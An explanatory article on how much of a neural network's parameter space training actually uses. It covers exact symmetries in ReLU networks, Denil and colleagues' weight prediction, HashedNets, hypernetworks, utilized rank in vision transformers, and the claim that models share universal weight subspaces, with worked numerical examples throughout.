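# Parameter redundancy in trained neural networks: how much of its parameter space does training use?

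## What does it mean for a parameter to be redundant?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those steps. Training starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and researchers have long studied how many of them a trained network needs. This matters in practice because training a network with more parameters takes more memory and arithmetic. It also matters for understanding what networks learn, because a large network that behaves like a small model is much easier to explain once someone has found the small model.

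### A network small enough to work by hand

A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix and passes each result through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the products are −2 and 2, and ReLU turns them into 0 and 2. Each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The next layer multiplies that neuron's output by other weights, called its outgoing weights. Many networks also add a constant to each neuron, called a bias, but the examples below leave biases out.

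The smallest ReLU network without biases has one input, one neuron and one output, and computes f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x). Its parameter space is a plane with one axis for w and one for v, and each point in the plane represents a function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call the map from points to functions the realization map. Redundancy in the strictest sense means that this map sends many points to the same function.

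Suppose the network should output 2 when the input is 1. The loss measures how far the output is from 2, here as half the squared error, ½(vw − 2)². At w = v = 1 the loss is 0.5. The gradient lists the slope of the loss along each axis, and both slopes here are −1. Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope, so with a step size of 0.1 both weights move to 1.1, the output rises to 1.21 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes less compute but is noisier. Adam, another widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the two slopes were −1 and −0.01, SGD would move the weights by 0.1 and 0.001, whereas Adam's first step would move both by 0.1, so the two methods would move in different directions from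 the same point.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). For example, it sends (1, 1) to (3, 6) and (2, −1) to (0, 0). Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction, and this matrix has singular values 5 and 0. If the 4 becomes 4.01, the rank rises to 2, but the singular values are about 5.008 and 0.002, so in practice the matrix still acts in one direction. People who call a trained weight matrix "low-rank" nearly always mean this approximate version. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 1, 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

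A subspace is a flat slice of a larger space, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Projecting a point onto a subspace finds the nearest point inside it. The projection of (3, 1) onto the line through (1, 1) is (2, 2), and the remainder, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the line. The squared length of the original, 10, splits into 8 and 2, so 80% of it lies in the subspace. Researchers mean a percentage like this when they say that a gradient lies "mostly" in a small subspace.

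The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction of parameter space. At w = 1, v = 2, the tiny network fits its one example perfectly. The Hessian there has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along two perpendicular directions, are 5 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction (1, −2), where the loss is nearly flat because raising w slightly and lowering v by twice as much hardly changes the product vw.

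### Three claims that sound alike

A trained network is *compressible after training* if fewer numbers can describe the finished network with little loss of accuracy. A network is *trainable with fewer degrees of freedom* if it still performs well when training is limited from the start to changing only a few numbers independently. Training is *confined* if, without restrictions, it moves the parameters in only a few directions. People often cite evidence for one of these properties as support for another, and small examples show why this is a mistake.

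A network that can be compressed after training may still need many degrees of freedom during training. Suppose a model multiplies 1,000 unrelated inputs by 1,000 weights and adds up the results, and the right answer is always input number 417. Training from zero drives weight 417 to 1 and leaves the others at 0, so one position and one value describe the trained model. If training is instead restricted from the start to a random line through the starting point, the best point on that line removes, on average, 0.1% of the squared error. Removing 90% takes 900 random directions. The short description requires knowing which weight matters, and that is known only after full training.

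A network that can be trained with few degrees of freedom may also use more of them when all its parameters are free. If the two-parameter network starts at w = 1, v = 0, training v alone brings it to 2 and the loss to zero, so one degree of freedom is enough. When both parameters are trained in very small steps, only v moves at first, because the slope of the loss along w is proportional to v, which starts at zero. Then w starts to change too, and the path curves to an end point near w = 1.60, v = 1.25. Small-step gradient descent keeps w² − v² at its initial value, here 1, and that fixes the end point. No straight line contains this path, so free training uses both directions even though one is enough to reach zero loss.

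A network may not be compressible even if training moved its weights in only a few directions. Suppose three weights start at the random values (0.31, −1.20, 0.74) and training can move them only along the vector (1, 2, −1). If it moves them by 0.5 times that vector, they finish at (0.81, −0.20, 0.24). Someone who already has the starting values and the vector needs only the number 0.5 to recover the final weights. Anyone else needs all three final weights, which show no pattern.

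*Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which argues for building generators that output network weights directly, is an example of how easily these ideas are confused. In one paragraph it cites both successful training inside low-dimensional subspaces and reports that SGD explores only a tiny subspace, and concludes that good weights occupy "a thin, structured manifold". It adds a caveat about whether one dominant subspace exists, but this applies only to the claim that SGD stays in a small subspace, not to the results on restricted training.

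### Exact redundancy: swapping and rescaling

Some redundancy follows from a network's arithmetic and can be shown without experiments. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in parameter space but doesn't change the function it computes, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order.

ReLU networks have a second symmetry of this kind. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number c and its outgoing weights by 1/c leaves its contribution unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 on the input (3, 1). With c = 2, the weights become (2, −2) and 1.5, and the contribution is still 1.5 × 4 = 6. This works because multiplying ReLU's input by c multiplies its output by c. The S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh lack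 this property, so the rescaling symmetry fails for them, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains.

Rescaling adds to the count of redundant parameters, but swapping neurons does not. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), separates continuous symmetries, which join equivalent settings into connected flat sets, from discrete ones, which only place separate copies across the space. Rescaling is continuous because c can take any positive value, so each neuron contributes one direction along which the function stays constant. Swapping is discrete because two neurons cannot be partly swapped.

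A layer of 500 ReLU neurons without biases that reads the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image and feeds one output has 784 × 500 = 392,000 incoming weights and 500 outgoing weights, or 392,500 parameters. Rescaling removes one dimension per neuron, 500 in total, or 0.13%. Swapping neurons produces 500! copies of every network, a number with 1,135 digits, but removes no dimensions. Sorting the neurons by their outgoing weights would keep only one copy, and the remaining region of parameter space would still have 392,500 dimensions. Not having to store the order of the neurons saves about 3,770 bits, which is 0.12% of the network's size at 8 bits per weight.

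For one hidden layer, this count generally includes all the exact symmetries, because the geometry of the function constrains the weights. The function computed by a ReLU network has a crease wherever a neuron switches between zero and positive output. The position of the crease determines the neuron's incoming weights up to scale, and the change of slope across it determines the length of those weights multiplied by the outgoing weight. Only the split of this product between the two remains undetermined, and rescaling changes exactly that split. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that settings with no redundancy beyond swaps and rescaling are dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to any setting.

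Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that deeper networks can have extra symmetries that appear only when layers are stacked, some of them in networks where each pair of neighbouring layers has none. According to Zhao and colleagues, the experiments in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) found extra symmetries less often in wider networks and more often in deeper ones. The functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. Grillo and Montúfar showed that, in the best case, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons for every ReLU network whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Their networks have biases, which bring the example above to 393,001 parameters and a functional dimension of 392,501, so the share lost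 is still 0.13%.

This is hard to reconcile with a remark by Zhao and colleagues that symmetry explains a significant portion of the redundancy in modern models. The remark fits some architectures much better than others. Without the ReLU, the network in the example can compute only a weighted sum of its 784 inputs, so 784 numbers would be enough and 99.8% of its parameters are redundant. The survey also describes a symmetry in the attention layers of language models, where any invertible matrix can act on a head's query weights while its counterpart acts on the key weights. For a head of width 64 in a model of width 768, the sizes in the smallest GPT-2, this symmetry accounts for 64² = 4,096 of the 98,304 query and key parameters, or about 4%. For an ordinary ReLU layer the figure is about 0.1%, so exact symmetry cannot explain reports that 95% of a network's weights are redundant.

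Rescaling does complicate measurements of curvature. Rescaling the tiny network by c = 4 moves it from w = 1, v = 2 to w = 4, v = 0.5. The function is identical, but the larger Hessian eigenvalue rises from 5 to 16.25. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that, for a Hessian that tracks changes in a network's outputs, rescaling preserves the rank but in general alters the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Rescaling therefore never changes the number of directions with exactly zero curvature, but it can change how many count as "steep". That count depends partly on which of many equivalent parameter settings training happened to reach.

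### Redundancy that comes from data and training

Any redundancy that symmetry doesn't explain must come from the data and from where training ends up. The data alone can make many parameters redundant. If one pixel is black (zero) in every image, the 500 weights connected to it never affect an output. That is as many redundant parameters as rescaling produces in the whole layer.

Training can also move a network towards the exceptional settings in Ramakrishnan's classification, such as one where two neurons have parallel incoming weights. Neurons with incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) and outgoing weights 3 and 1 can be replaced by a single neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 5. If training arranged the example's 500 neurons into 25 groups with parallel incoming weights, 25 neurons could compute the same function and exactly 95% of the weights would be surplus.

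Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) made an early measurement of both effects in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and counted the independent directions in which small parameter changes alter its outputs. The network has 25,720 parameters, and symmetry alone would leave 25,630 such directions. On random-noise inputs, the network had all of them before training and 24,769 after. The count was lower on the digit images and fell steadily during training. The gap between the count and the maximum grew with network width. Adding noise to the training images raised the count towards the maximum, which is good evidence that the regularity of the images had kept it low. Randomly relabelling some of the images also raised it, most clearly in networks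 50 and 60 neurons wide.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the measure is strict because it counts a direction as used even if the outputs barely respond to it. Claims that most weights are redundant rest on a looser standard that accepts small errors, and only experiments can show how many more parameters are redundant by that standard.

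## Can most of a layer's weights be predicted from a few?

The best-known claim of this looser kind comes from Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*. They reported predicting more than 95% of a network's weights, in the best case, with no drop in accuracy. Their accuracy figures all come from networks in which training could change only a few weights from the start, so they test whether a network can be trained with fewer degrees of freedom. The paper also shows pictures in which a random few weights of a trained neuron are enough to redraw the rest, but it gives no accuracy figures for finished networks whose weights were erased and filled in this way.

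Denil and colleagues wanted to reduce how much data machines exchange when they train one network together. The machines must keep exchanging updated weights, and each extra machine helps less. In one system the paper cites, 81 machines cut the time per batch by a factor of 12, and 128 machines cut it by a factor of only about 14. If fewer weights changed, the machines would have less to exchange.

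### Fixing one factor and learning the other

A layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has a 784 × 500 weight matrix W, where each column holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Denil and colleagues write W as a product UV. If U is 784 × 78 and V is 78 × 500, the two factors have 100,152 entries in total, compared with 392,000 in W.

Training both factors gave worse results than training W directly. One difficulty is that the factors are not unique, since (UQ)(Q⁻¹V) equals UV for any invertible matrix Q. Attention heads have the same kind of symmetry. Denil and colleagues therefore fix U before training and train only V, which has 39,000 entries. They call the columns of U a dictionary because every neuron's weights are a weighted sum of those columns.

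For images, they took the dictionary from a familiar observation: in networks trained on photographs, the first layer's weights vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. A neuron's incoming weights can therefore be treated as a smooth function over pixel positions. Training learns the function's values at a few randomly chosen positions, and kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a smooth function through known points, supplies the others:

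w = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹w_α

Here α is the set of chosen positions, w_α lists the learned weights at those positions, and w lists the weights at all positions. The kernel k(i, j) is a function that measures how similar the weights at positions i and j should be. Denil and colleagues used exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between the two pixels and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The matrix K holds the similarities among the chosen positions, and the matrix k holds those between the chosen positions and all positions. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that makes the fit smoother and less exact. Everything in front of w_α depends only on positions, so it is the fixed matrix U, and w_α is one column of V.

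### One prediction by hand

Suppose a neuron reads three pixels in a row, and training has set the outer two weights to 0.8 and 0.4. Let σ = 1 and λ = 0. Neighbouring pixels have similarity exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, and pixels two apart have exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. K has rows (1, 0.135) and (0.135, 1), so K⁻¹w_α is about (0.760, 0.297). The predicted middle weight is 0.607 × 0.760 + 0.607 × 0.297 ≈ 0.641, a little above the average of its neighbours. With λ = 0.1, the three weights would be about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.37, because λ flattens the fitted curve, even at the learned positions.

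With λ = 0, the matrix U in this example has rows (1, 0), (0.534, 0.534) and (0, 1), so the middle weight is 0.534 times the sum of the outer two, whatever training does. A neuron that detects thin lines might need the weights (1, −2, 1), but with outer weights of 1 and 1, the middle weight must be 1.07.

Denil and colleagues also point out that predicting weights is equivalent to shrinking the image by a fixed rule and training a smaller layer on the result. The neuron's total, 0.8x₁ + 0.641x₂ + 0.4x₃, equals 0.8(x₁ + 0.534x₂) + 0.4(x₃ + 0.534x₂). This is an ordinary neuron with two weights and two inputs, where each input is a blurred pixel.

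### Deeper layers and groups of neurons

Neurons in a hidden layer have no positions to show which are neighbours, so for the second layer of a fully connected network, Denil and colleagues measured similarity from data. They first trained each layer without labels as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. They then ran the training data through the pretrained layer and used the covariance of its neurons' outputs as the kernel. With this kernel, the formula gives similar outgoing weights to neurons that tend to be active together. Finally, they trained the network on the labels with the kernel fixed.

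They also split each layer's neurons into groups, which they call columns, and gave each group its own random set of learned positions. If all 500 neurons share one set of 78 positions, W has rank at most 78. With ten groups of 50 neurons, each group's weights can be independent of the others', and the rank can reach 500. The method then no longer forces W to be low-rank, though it still limits which patterns of weights each neuron can have.

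Their test network for handwritten digits had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs. Without biases it had 392,000 + 250,000 + 5,000 = 647,000 weights, and they never predicted the last 5,000. If they trained only a tenth of the weights in the first two layers, they trained 78 × 500 = 39,000 weights in the first layer, 50 × 500 = 25,000 in the second and all 5,000 in the last, for a total of 69,000, or 10.7% of the network's weights.

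This count leaves out the dictionaries. The first layer's dictionary needs little storage because a program can regenerate it from the chosen positions. The second layer's dictionary depends on a 500 × 500 covariance matrix with 125,250 distinct entries, five times the 25,000 weights learned in that layer. Leaving out the dictionaries is reasonable when the aim is to reduce traffic between machines, since each machine needs only one copy. But the count of learned weights is far too low as a measure of how much information the second layer needs.

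### What the experiments found

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Denil and colleagues compared an ordinary network with six restricted ones.

| Version | Dictionary in the first layer | Dictionary in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| LowRank | trained together with V | trained together with V |
| RandCon | a random subset of inputs; all other weights are zero | the same |
| RandFixU | random Gaussian numbers | the same |
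| SE-Emp | smoothness over pixel positions | covariance of neuron outputs |
| SE-Emp2 | smoothness over pixel positions | squared covariance |
| SE-AE | smoothness over pixel positions | features of a pretrained autoencoder |

SE-Emp and SE-Emp2 did substantially better than the other restricted versions, especially when training could change few weights. Part of LowRank's disadvantage may come from its lack of autoencoder pretraining. Denil and colleagues used this pretraining for every other version but left it out for LowRank because it was extremely unstable there.

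They ran a similar test on TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and covariance kernels in both. The input was a short list of sound features for each moment of speech, so the predictions could not rely on pixel smoothness. They plotted the error rate against the share of weights learned but did not state a conclusion from it.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a convolutional network, which slides small patches of weights called filters across the image. It had three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 500 neurons, all with the smoothness kernel. They described the effect of learning only 25% of the weights as negligible. The last test used reconstruction ICA, a single-layer method that learns features from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs,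 they could predict more than half of the weights without a substantial loss of accuracy. When they gave the version with predicted weights twice as many features, so that it had as many learned weights as the ordinary version, it was more accurate.

Denil and colleagues never name the network behind the 95% figure. It can't come from the photograph experiments, where the claims reach only 75% and somewhat over half. That leaves digits or speech, and a reviewer singled out the digit case for its very large savings. If the figure refers to the digit network and covers all its weights, each first-layer neuron had about 33 learned weights and each second-layer neuron about 21. Shakibi, the second author, makes a milder claim in the abstract of the thesis *Predicting parameters in deep learning* (2014), saying that training could learn as little as 10% of the parameters in some cases "without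 a significant loss".

### What the fixed factor already contains

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, one reviewer thought that shrinking the images, or compressing them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, might save as much as predicting the weights. The reviewer also argued that the experiments supported only a weak claim, that models with predictable weights exist. The more interesting claim would be that a large network restricted in this way beats a smaller ordinary network, but the paper did not compare the two.

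The first objection is strong, as the blurred-pixel arithmetic shows. In the three-pixel example, the strips (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.10, 0.71) give the same pair of blurred values, so neither this layer nor any later one can distinguish them. The digit network has the same limitation. If it learns 5% of its first-layer weights in ten groups, the layer receives at most 390 blurred values computed from 784 pixels, so at least 394 independent changes to an image have no effect on the output. This reduces accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and pixels near the border are usually blank. Much of the redundancy in this case therefore comes from the images. The rebuttal includes a promise to compare the kernels with other dictionaries such as PCA, but the published figures contain no PCA curve.

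Image smoothness is only part of the reason the weights can be predicted. A reviewer asked for a test with the smoothness kernel in the first layer and a random dictionary in the second, to check whether the covariance kernel contributed anything. The authors replied that they had run this test and that it did worse than SE-Emp and SE-Emp2, but they did not publish the curve. If so, the data-driven dictionary did help, by carrying information from the training data into weights that count as "not learned".

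The results on photographs were also weaker than described in the summary. One NeurIPS reviewer estimated from the CIFAR-10 plot that accuracy fell by about 5 to 6 percentage points when half the weights were predicted, which is hard to call negligible, and judged that the photograph datasets needed at least 40% of the weights. The reviewer also saw a clear benefit from doubling the number of features only on CIFAR-10. Another reviewer complained that the submission used only image data, and the speech test in the published version seems to have been added in response.

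### Sharing weights at random

In *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015) compared multi-layer networks whose connections share weights with smaller ordinary networks. Each layer of their HashedNets has a short list of trainable numbers. A hash function, a fixed rule whose output looks random, assigns each connection to one entry in the list, and a second hash function decides whether the connection uses the entry's value or its negative. Neither choice depends on the data, and the program can recompute both at any time, so it doesn't have to store them.

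For example, a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs has 16 + 8 = 24 connections. If each layer has three shared values, the network has six trainable numbers. An ordinary network with six weights and the same inputs and outputs would have only one hidden neuron. During training, the gradient for a shared value is the sum of the gradients at all the connections that use it, with the sign flipped for connections that use its negative.

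Chen and colleagues tested networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and seven harder image sets. On MNIST, with one hidden layer and an eighth of the original number of parameters, the hashed network had an error rate of 1.45%, compared with 1.69% for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. At one sixty-fourth, the error rates were 2.79% for the hashed network and 6.28% for the ordinary one, which had only about 16 hidden neurons at that size. Across the eight datasets and two network depths, the hashed network beat the ordinary one in 11 of 16 comparisons at one eighth and 15 of 16 at one sixty-fourth.

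They also tested a method in the style of Denil and colleagues, with a fixed random Gaussian matrix as U. It had higher error than the equal-size network in all 32 comparisons, and with one sixty-fourth of the weights its error on MNIST was 29%. At that size each first-layer neuron has about 12 learned weights. Since all neurons share U, the whole network receives each image as only about 12 random mixtures of its pixels, which explains much of the error. Hashing combines the pixels differently for each neuron, so the layer as a whole loses much less information. The test is unfair to the 2013 method because it left out that method's smoothness kernels and separate groups of neurons. But it does show that whether a small number of learned weights is enough depends on the fixed part.

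The random factor did better with a larger budget. Chen and colleagues took the storage of a network with 50 neurons per hidden layer and widened the layers without adding parameters. Every method then improved on the ordinary network. Hashing did best at 8 to 16 times the original number of connections, and at 8 times the MNIST error fell from 3% to 1.61%.

### Networks that output another network's weights

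Later researchers replaced the fixed formula with a hypernetwork, a second neural network that outputs the weights of the first. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) trained one that took as input a network's architecture, represented as a graph of its operations. At each training step, the hypernetwork produced weights for several architectures from a collection of one million. Those networks classified a batch of images, and gradient descent updated the hypernetwork to reduce their errors. The hypernetwork never received trained weights as examples.

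In under a second, it could then output all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that was not in the collection. Without direct training, ResNet-50 with these weights classified 58.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Ordinary training reached 61.8% after one pass through the data and 93.5% after 50. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correct answer was among the network's top five guesses for 5.3% of images with the predicted weights, compared with 92.9% after full training.

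*Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien, 2023) introduced a far larger successor, with 654 million parameters. Starting training from its predicted weights helped early on, but most of the advantage later disappeared. ResNet-50 reached 35.0% accuracy on ImageNet after one pass from predicted weights and 20.6% from random ones, but after 90 passes the figures were 76.2% and 76.0%. Because the hypernetwork has 27 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, its predictions are not evidence that ResNet-50 can be described briefly.

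Unlike trained weights, the predicted weights were also nearly the same from one network to another. Knyazev and colleagues compared weight matrices of the same shape from many networks, using a distance that is near 0 for parallel matrices and near 1 for unrelated ones. For matrices of size 1,024 × 1,024, the average distance was 0.895 between trained weights and 0.095 between predicted ones. The earlier version's design also encouraged repetition, because it generated blocks of 64 × 64 connections and copied them to fill larger layers. A layer connecting 512 channels to 512 would consist of 64 copies of one block.

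*LoGAH* (2024) extended the approach to image transformers and GPT-2 language models with up to 774 million parameters, by training on small architectures and predicting weights for larger ones. *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (Soro, Andreis and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from trained weights. It converts the weights of existing networks into a sequence of discrete symbols and trains a transformer to continue such sequences, as a language model continues text. The generated weights are competitive for datasets and architectures represented in the training collection. For a new dataset, they perform close to random initialisation at first and are useful only as a starting point for further training. So far, generators can reproduce the kinds of solution in their training data, but solving a new task still takes gradient descent on that task.

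### What a fixed map from few numbers can reach

The number of inputs to a hypernetwork is a meaningful count only if the generator is restricted. If the generator can be any function, a single input number can select any setting of a network's weights, because a line contains as many points as a space of any dimension. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (Zhang, 2026) makes this point and then studies affine generators, in which the full list of P weights and biases is θ = Aξ + a, where ξ is a list of M adjustable numbers and A and a are fixed. HashedNets fit this form exactly, with one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row of A. Training in a fixed random subspace also fits. Low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning large models, does not, because it trains both factors of a product, the step that failed in 2013, and so its weights are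 not an affine function of the trained numbers.

Zhang fixes the architecture and the map first, and only then names the function that the network must imitate. The functions take d inputs between 0 and 1, and their output can change by at most the distance between two inputs raised to a power α, with α no greater than 1. The theorem concerns the largest error on the hardest such function, when someone has made the best possible choice of fully connected ReLU architecture, map and ξ. Up to constant factors, for M of at least 4 and P large enough, this error is

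(P · min{M, P})^(−α/d)

Suppose d = 2 and α = 1. The worst-case error halves if P becomes four times larger while M stays fixed, or if M becomes four times larger while P stays fixed, as long as M remains below P. If all the weights are free (M = P), making the network four times larger cuts the error to a quarter. Even four adjustable numbers can therefore achieve any accuracy in a large enough network, although the error falls more slowly as the network grows than it would with all weights free. The matching lower bound holds for every map of this kind, including hashing, so no other way of tying weights in a fully connected ReLU network can improve the rate.

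The construction behind the theorem has little to do with ordinary training. Each adjustable number stores a long string of binary digits, and a very deep network reads the digits out one after another. There are few adjustable numbers, but the amount of information each one holds grows with P. With b bits per number, there are only 2^(Mb) possible settings, so the worst-case error cannot fall below the order of (Mb)^(−α/d), however many weights the map fills in. Zhang also makes clear that the theorem does not show that gradient descent could find the right ξ or that a random map would achieve the rate. The theorem also does not count the entries of A and a, which can number more than P × M.

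The theorem's scale is also far from that of the experiments. With its constants, the guarantee for functions of only two inputs begins at about 2.7 billion weights, though Zhang chose constants that are easy to check and did not try to make them small. For a 784-pixel image and α = 1, the exponent is −1/784, so making P × M a million times larger lowers the worst-case error by less than 2%. Networks succeed on images because the functions they need to represent are far from the worst case, so a worst-case theorem cannot explain that success.

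Zhang cites the 2013 result as support for substantial redundancy in trained weights, but notes that it gives no guarantee for a whole class of functions, because its predictors and chosen positions depend on the task. In the three-pixel strip example, a smoothness dictionary that works well for digits makes some pairs of inputs indistinguishable, so the network cannot compute any function that must give them different outputs, however large the rest of it is. Denil and colleagues showed that, for a few particular tasks, someone who knew enough about the data could choose most of a layer's weight patterns in advance and train only the rest.

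## How much can a trained layer be compressed?

Denil and colleagues fixed part of each layer before training, whereas compression after training starts from the finished weights. The rank of a trained weight matrix is a poor guide to how much it can be compressed. A low-rank matrix takes far fewer numbers to store, but trained matrices nearly always have full rank, even when a much smaller matrix could replace them.

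### Why the rank misleads

The random weights at the start of training almost always have full rank, because one row would be a combination of the others only by exact coincidence. Suppose the starting matrix has rows (0.3, −1.2) and (0.7, 0.4), and training adds a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The result has rows (1.3, 0.8) and (2.7, 4.4) and rank 2, even though the change from training has rank 1. Seeing what training changed therefore requires subtracting the starting weights.

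Singular values are more useful than the rank, and an effective rank condenses them into one number. A common version counts how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach a chosen share of the energy, which is the sum of all the squared singular values. A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 has an energy of 100 + 25 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 130.25. The two largest values hold 96% of the energy and the three largest hold 99.04%, so the effective rank is 2 at a 95% threshold and 3 at a 99% threshold. At 99.99% it is 5, the full rank.

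A layer's effective rank should be compared with that of a random matrix. A large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers needs about 77% of its singular values to reach 99% of its energy, and about half to reach 90%. A trained 1,000 × 1,000 layer that needs 700 directions for 99% of its energy is therefore barely different from an untrained one by this measure.

A layer can be compressible even when none of its singular values is small, because singular values don't depend on which inputs the layer receives. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, −2) has singular values of about 3.2 and 2.2. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1), projecting each row onto that line gives a rank-1 matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (−0.5, −0.5), that produces the same outputs. Both matrices send (1, 1) to (4, −1), and although they give different outputs for (1, −1), the layer never receives that input.

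### Utilized rank

Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, applied this idea to whole networks. They ran training images through a network, found the directions that hold most of the energy in each layer's inputs and outputs, and projected the layer's weights onto both sets. They call the rank of the projected matrix the utilized rank. They searched separately, for each layer's inputs and outputs, for the smallest number of directions that lowered validation accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

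The main examples are two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention layers. Both were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Measuring rank as the number of singular values needed to capture 99.99% of the energy, the original matrices averaged 94% of the maximum possible rank in ViT-B/16 and 81% in ViT-L/16. After projection, the averages fell to 35% and 20%.

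The largest layers in ViT-B/16 are 768 × 3,072, or about 2.36 million weights. Splitting one at 35% of full rank, or 269 directions, into two factors like Denil and colleagues' U and V leaves 269 × (768 + 3,072) ≈ 1.03 million entries, 44% of the original. Across the whole network, Garg and colleagues kept 48% of the parameters of ViT-B/16 and 25% of those of ViT-L/16. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.7% for ViT-B/16 and stayed at 79.5% for ViT-L/16.

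Garg and colleagues fine-tuned the compressed transformers for 300 passes through ImageNet. The models had a lot of accuracy to recover, because the search allowed a loss of 0.1 percentage points for each of two projections in about 50 layers, or around 10 points in total. The final accuracies therefore show that a network of this smaller shape, started from the trained weights, can return to the original accuracy with much more training, but not that the discarded directions were useless.

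The utilized rank also depends on how much loss the search allows. Garg and colleagues varied this for ViT-B/16:

| Loss allowed per projection (percentage points) | Mean layer utilization | Parameters kept | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 94% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 76% | 81.2% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 54% | 80.8% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 48% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 31% | 79.9% |

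Other networks could be compressed less. DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller vision transformer, used 86% of its available rank and kept 99% of its parameters. ResNet-101 kept 66% of its parameters and lost one percentage point of accuracy.

### The same network on a harder task

The share of available rank that a network uses changes with the task and the data, even when the architecture stays the same. VGG19, an older image classifier, used 32% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 51% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. ViT-B/16 used 35% when trained on ImageNet from random weights. A version pretrained on a larger collection of images, with only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, used 69%. Garg and colleagues found that a version with all its weights trained on ImageNet after pretraining used 57%.

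The paper attributes the 69% (rounded to 70% in its abstract) to self-supervised pretraining, which uses no human labels, but the pretraining method, SWAG, is weakly supervised, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Either way, the low figure of 35% applies to one network on one task and is not a fixed measure of redundancy in the architecture. Pretraining seems to use directions that ImageNet classification alone leaves unused, and subsequent training on ImageNet leaves some of them unused again. Compressing a general-purpose model using images from one task may therefore remove directions that the next task needs.

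### Do many networks share the same directions?

Garg and colleagues compressed one network at a time. If different networks used the same few directions, one stored set of directions could serve them all, and each network would need only a short list of coefficients. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, claim that networks with the same architecture do share such directions, "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". The latest version, from October 2026, covers more than 1,200 models. These are the main groups:

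| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters for the language model Mistral-7B | 500 | one base model |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | public downloads, many of them fine-tuned |
| GPT-2 language models | 177 | mostly fine-tuned |
| LLaMA-3 8B language models | 50 | fine-tuned |
| Flan-T5 language models | 8 | fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | mostly trained from scratch |
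| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | trained from scratch |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | trained from scratch |

The simplest form of Kaushik and colleagues' extraction method is PCA. Each Mistral adapter stores 16 vectors per layer for each of its two factors, so 500 adapters give 8,000 vectors for one factor of one layer. Kaushik and colleagues subtract the average vector, keep the top few PCA directions and replace each vector with its projection onto them. They report that 16 or fewer directions account for most of the variance in every layer of the Mistral adapters.

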